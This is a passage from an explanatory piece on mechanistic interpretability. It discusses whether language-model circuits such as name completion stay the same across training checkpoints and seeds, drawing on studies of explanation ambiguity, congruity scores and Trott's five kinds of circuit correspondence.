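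Defining the circuit as an algorithm doesn't guarantee a single answer. The ambiguity also affects comparisons between checkpoints, because a search might return one map at the first checkpoint and another at the second even though both maps fit both checkpoints. Researchers can check for this by testing each map at the other checkpoint. The algorithm's location has changed only if a map that used to fit no longer does.

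Suppose algorithms X and Y both fit the model at the first checkpoint. If both still fit at the second, the tests have found no change, although they don't show which algorithm better describes the model. But if X still fits and Y no longer does, the computation has changed in some way that a researcher who tested only X would miss. Evidence that an algorithm persisted is therefore stronger when the researcher also tests the alternatives at both checkpoints.

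### Whether the ambiguity extends to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. Their own results are mixed. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more tasks than that. But the number grew with network size. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subgraphs.

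Results from He and colleagues suggest that a narrower question, which smallest set of heads controls the final answer, can have a unique answer in a real language model. On their patching test for name completion, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough in each of five GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random seed. GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, needed three heads. With a stricter success threshold of 95%, some of the five models also needed three. The uniqueness applies only to the smallest set, not to larger sets or to the algorithm that selects the answer.

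Sun and Toneva respond to Méloux and colleagues by comparing families of implementations. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence for two trained models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. The resulting score, congruity, is 0 if the model's activations always resemble its own variant's more and 1 if the two comparisons are indistinguishable.

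They first tried the method on models with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 small transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

On name completion, congruity averaged 0.73 within one of the two model families (Pythia and GPT-2), 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, and that interpreting the small model would therefore be enough. However, a researcher who studied only Pythia-160M would not learn about the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use. The models in each family also share training data, which could make their activations similar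 even if their algorithms differ. That problem would be worse for two checkpoints of one model, which also share a training history. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the method doesn't identify the algorithm.

Some of the ambiguity may be in the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes having too little evidence to choose between explanations from overdetermination, in which a network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behavior. Limiting the allowed explanations helps when there is too little evidence, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions. If a model has two sufficient mechanisms, "the circuit" does not refer to a single mechanism at that checkpoint, and measuring ordinary accuracy could not detect the loss of one of them later in training.

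### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

Trott distinguishes several ways the circuits of two models can correspond, rather than choosing one definition. Trott compares this to neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by their function, connections and gene expression even though no two brains are identical. The framework was developed for separate models, but it also applies to two checkpoints of the same model. The last column of the table applies it to the replaced name mover.

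| Kind of correspondence | What the two circuits share | After another head becomes the name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same thing | Holds if the new head copies names and the answer depends on it |
| Developmental | Appearance at a similar point in training | Fails if the new head took the role much later |
| Positional | The same layer, or a similar relative depth | Depends on the new head's layer |
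| Relational | The same interactions with other components | Holds if S-inhibition heads steer the new head |
| Configurational | A similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations | Unknown without comparing the weights or activations |

The arrangement of roles described earlier combines functional and relational correspondence. A strict comparison of subgraphs requires positional correspondence down to the individual head. Trott considers that requirement unreasonable for separately trained models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay about the paper, Trott imagines a study that finds two "noun phrase heads" in one layer of a small Pythia model. If the model were retrained with a new seed, there would be basically no reason to expect these heads to have the same numbers, but they might appear in a similar layer or have similar connections.

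Trott tested two of the five kinds, developmental and positional, on heads that attend to the previous token, called 1-back heads in the paper. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size, at 16 checkpoints. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the previous token, measured on sentences from ten English stories.

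Developmental correspondence was strong. In all four model sizes, 1-back attention emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed the behavior slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher peaks. Positional correspondence was weaker. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

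These results don't show whether individual heads kept the role. Each curve plots the highest score of any head in the model at each checkpoint, so it would stay level if one head lost the behavior just as another gained it. Only four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, and most of the turnover in larger Pythia models came later. The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly. Trott also acknowledges that the scores describe attention and that no experiment tested whether the models depended on these heads.

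Trott largely accepts that function alone should decide whether two circuits are the same, calling functional correspondence probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. The other kinds describe how circuits with the same function differ, and agreement on several of them makes it more likely that the functional match is real. Bayat Makou and colleagues draw a similar comparison with biology, where "degeneracy" means that different structures can perform the same function.

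### Which sense suits which purpose

Anyone who edits or monitors a model needs to know the subgraph. In Pythia 1B, head 15.7 was the main carrier of the subject's number at step 5,000, but by the end of training it had almost no influence on the choice of verb. For someone monitoring that head, knowing that the model still carried the number to the verb would not have helped, because a monitor has to be attached to a particular component.

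Editing and monitoring can require different evidence. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about interventions that change a model's answer through a normally dormant pathway. Critics said that such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, while defenders replied that they still let researchers predict and control the model. A dormant pathway may be good enough for an edit that forces a particular answer, but it is useless for monitoring because it is inactive during normal operation.

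The algorithm may be enough to explain or predict behavior. For example, from the name-completion algorithm we can predict that a model will have no strong preference between "John" and "Mary" if a third person gives the drink, since neither name repeats. The prediction is the same whichever heads do the copying. More specific predictions require a more detailed algorithm. To predict how an error in the position signal would affect the answer, we need to know how much the model relies on position and how much on the name itself.

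The arrangement of roles is most useful for finding the circuit again at a new checkpoint or in another model. A researcher can look for heads that copy names, and then for earlier heads that steer them, without assuming that any of them are in the same place as before.

Removing an ability is the most demanding of these purposes. A researcher who disables one sufficient subgraph may leave another working, and backup heads may restore part of the answer. The researcher therefore needs to find every mechanism in the checkpoint that can produce the behavior, and to search again after any further training.
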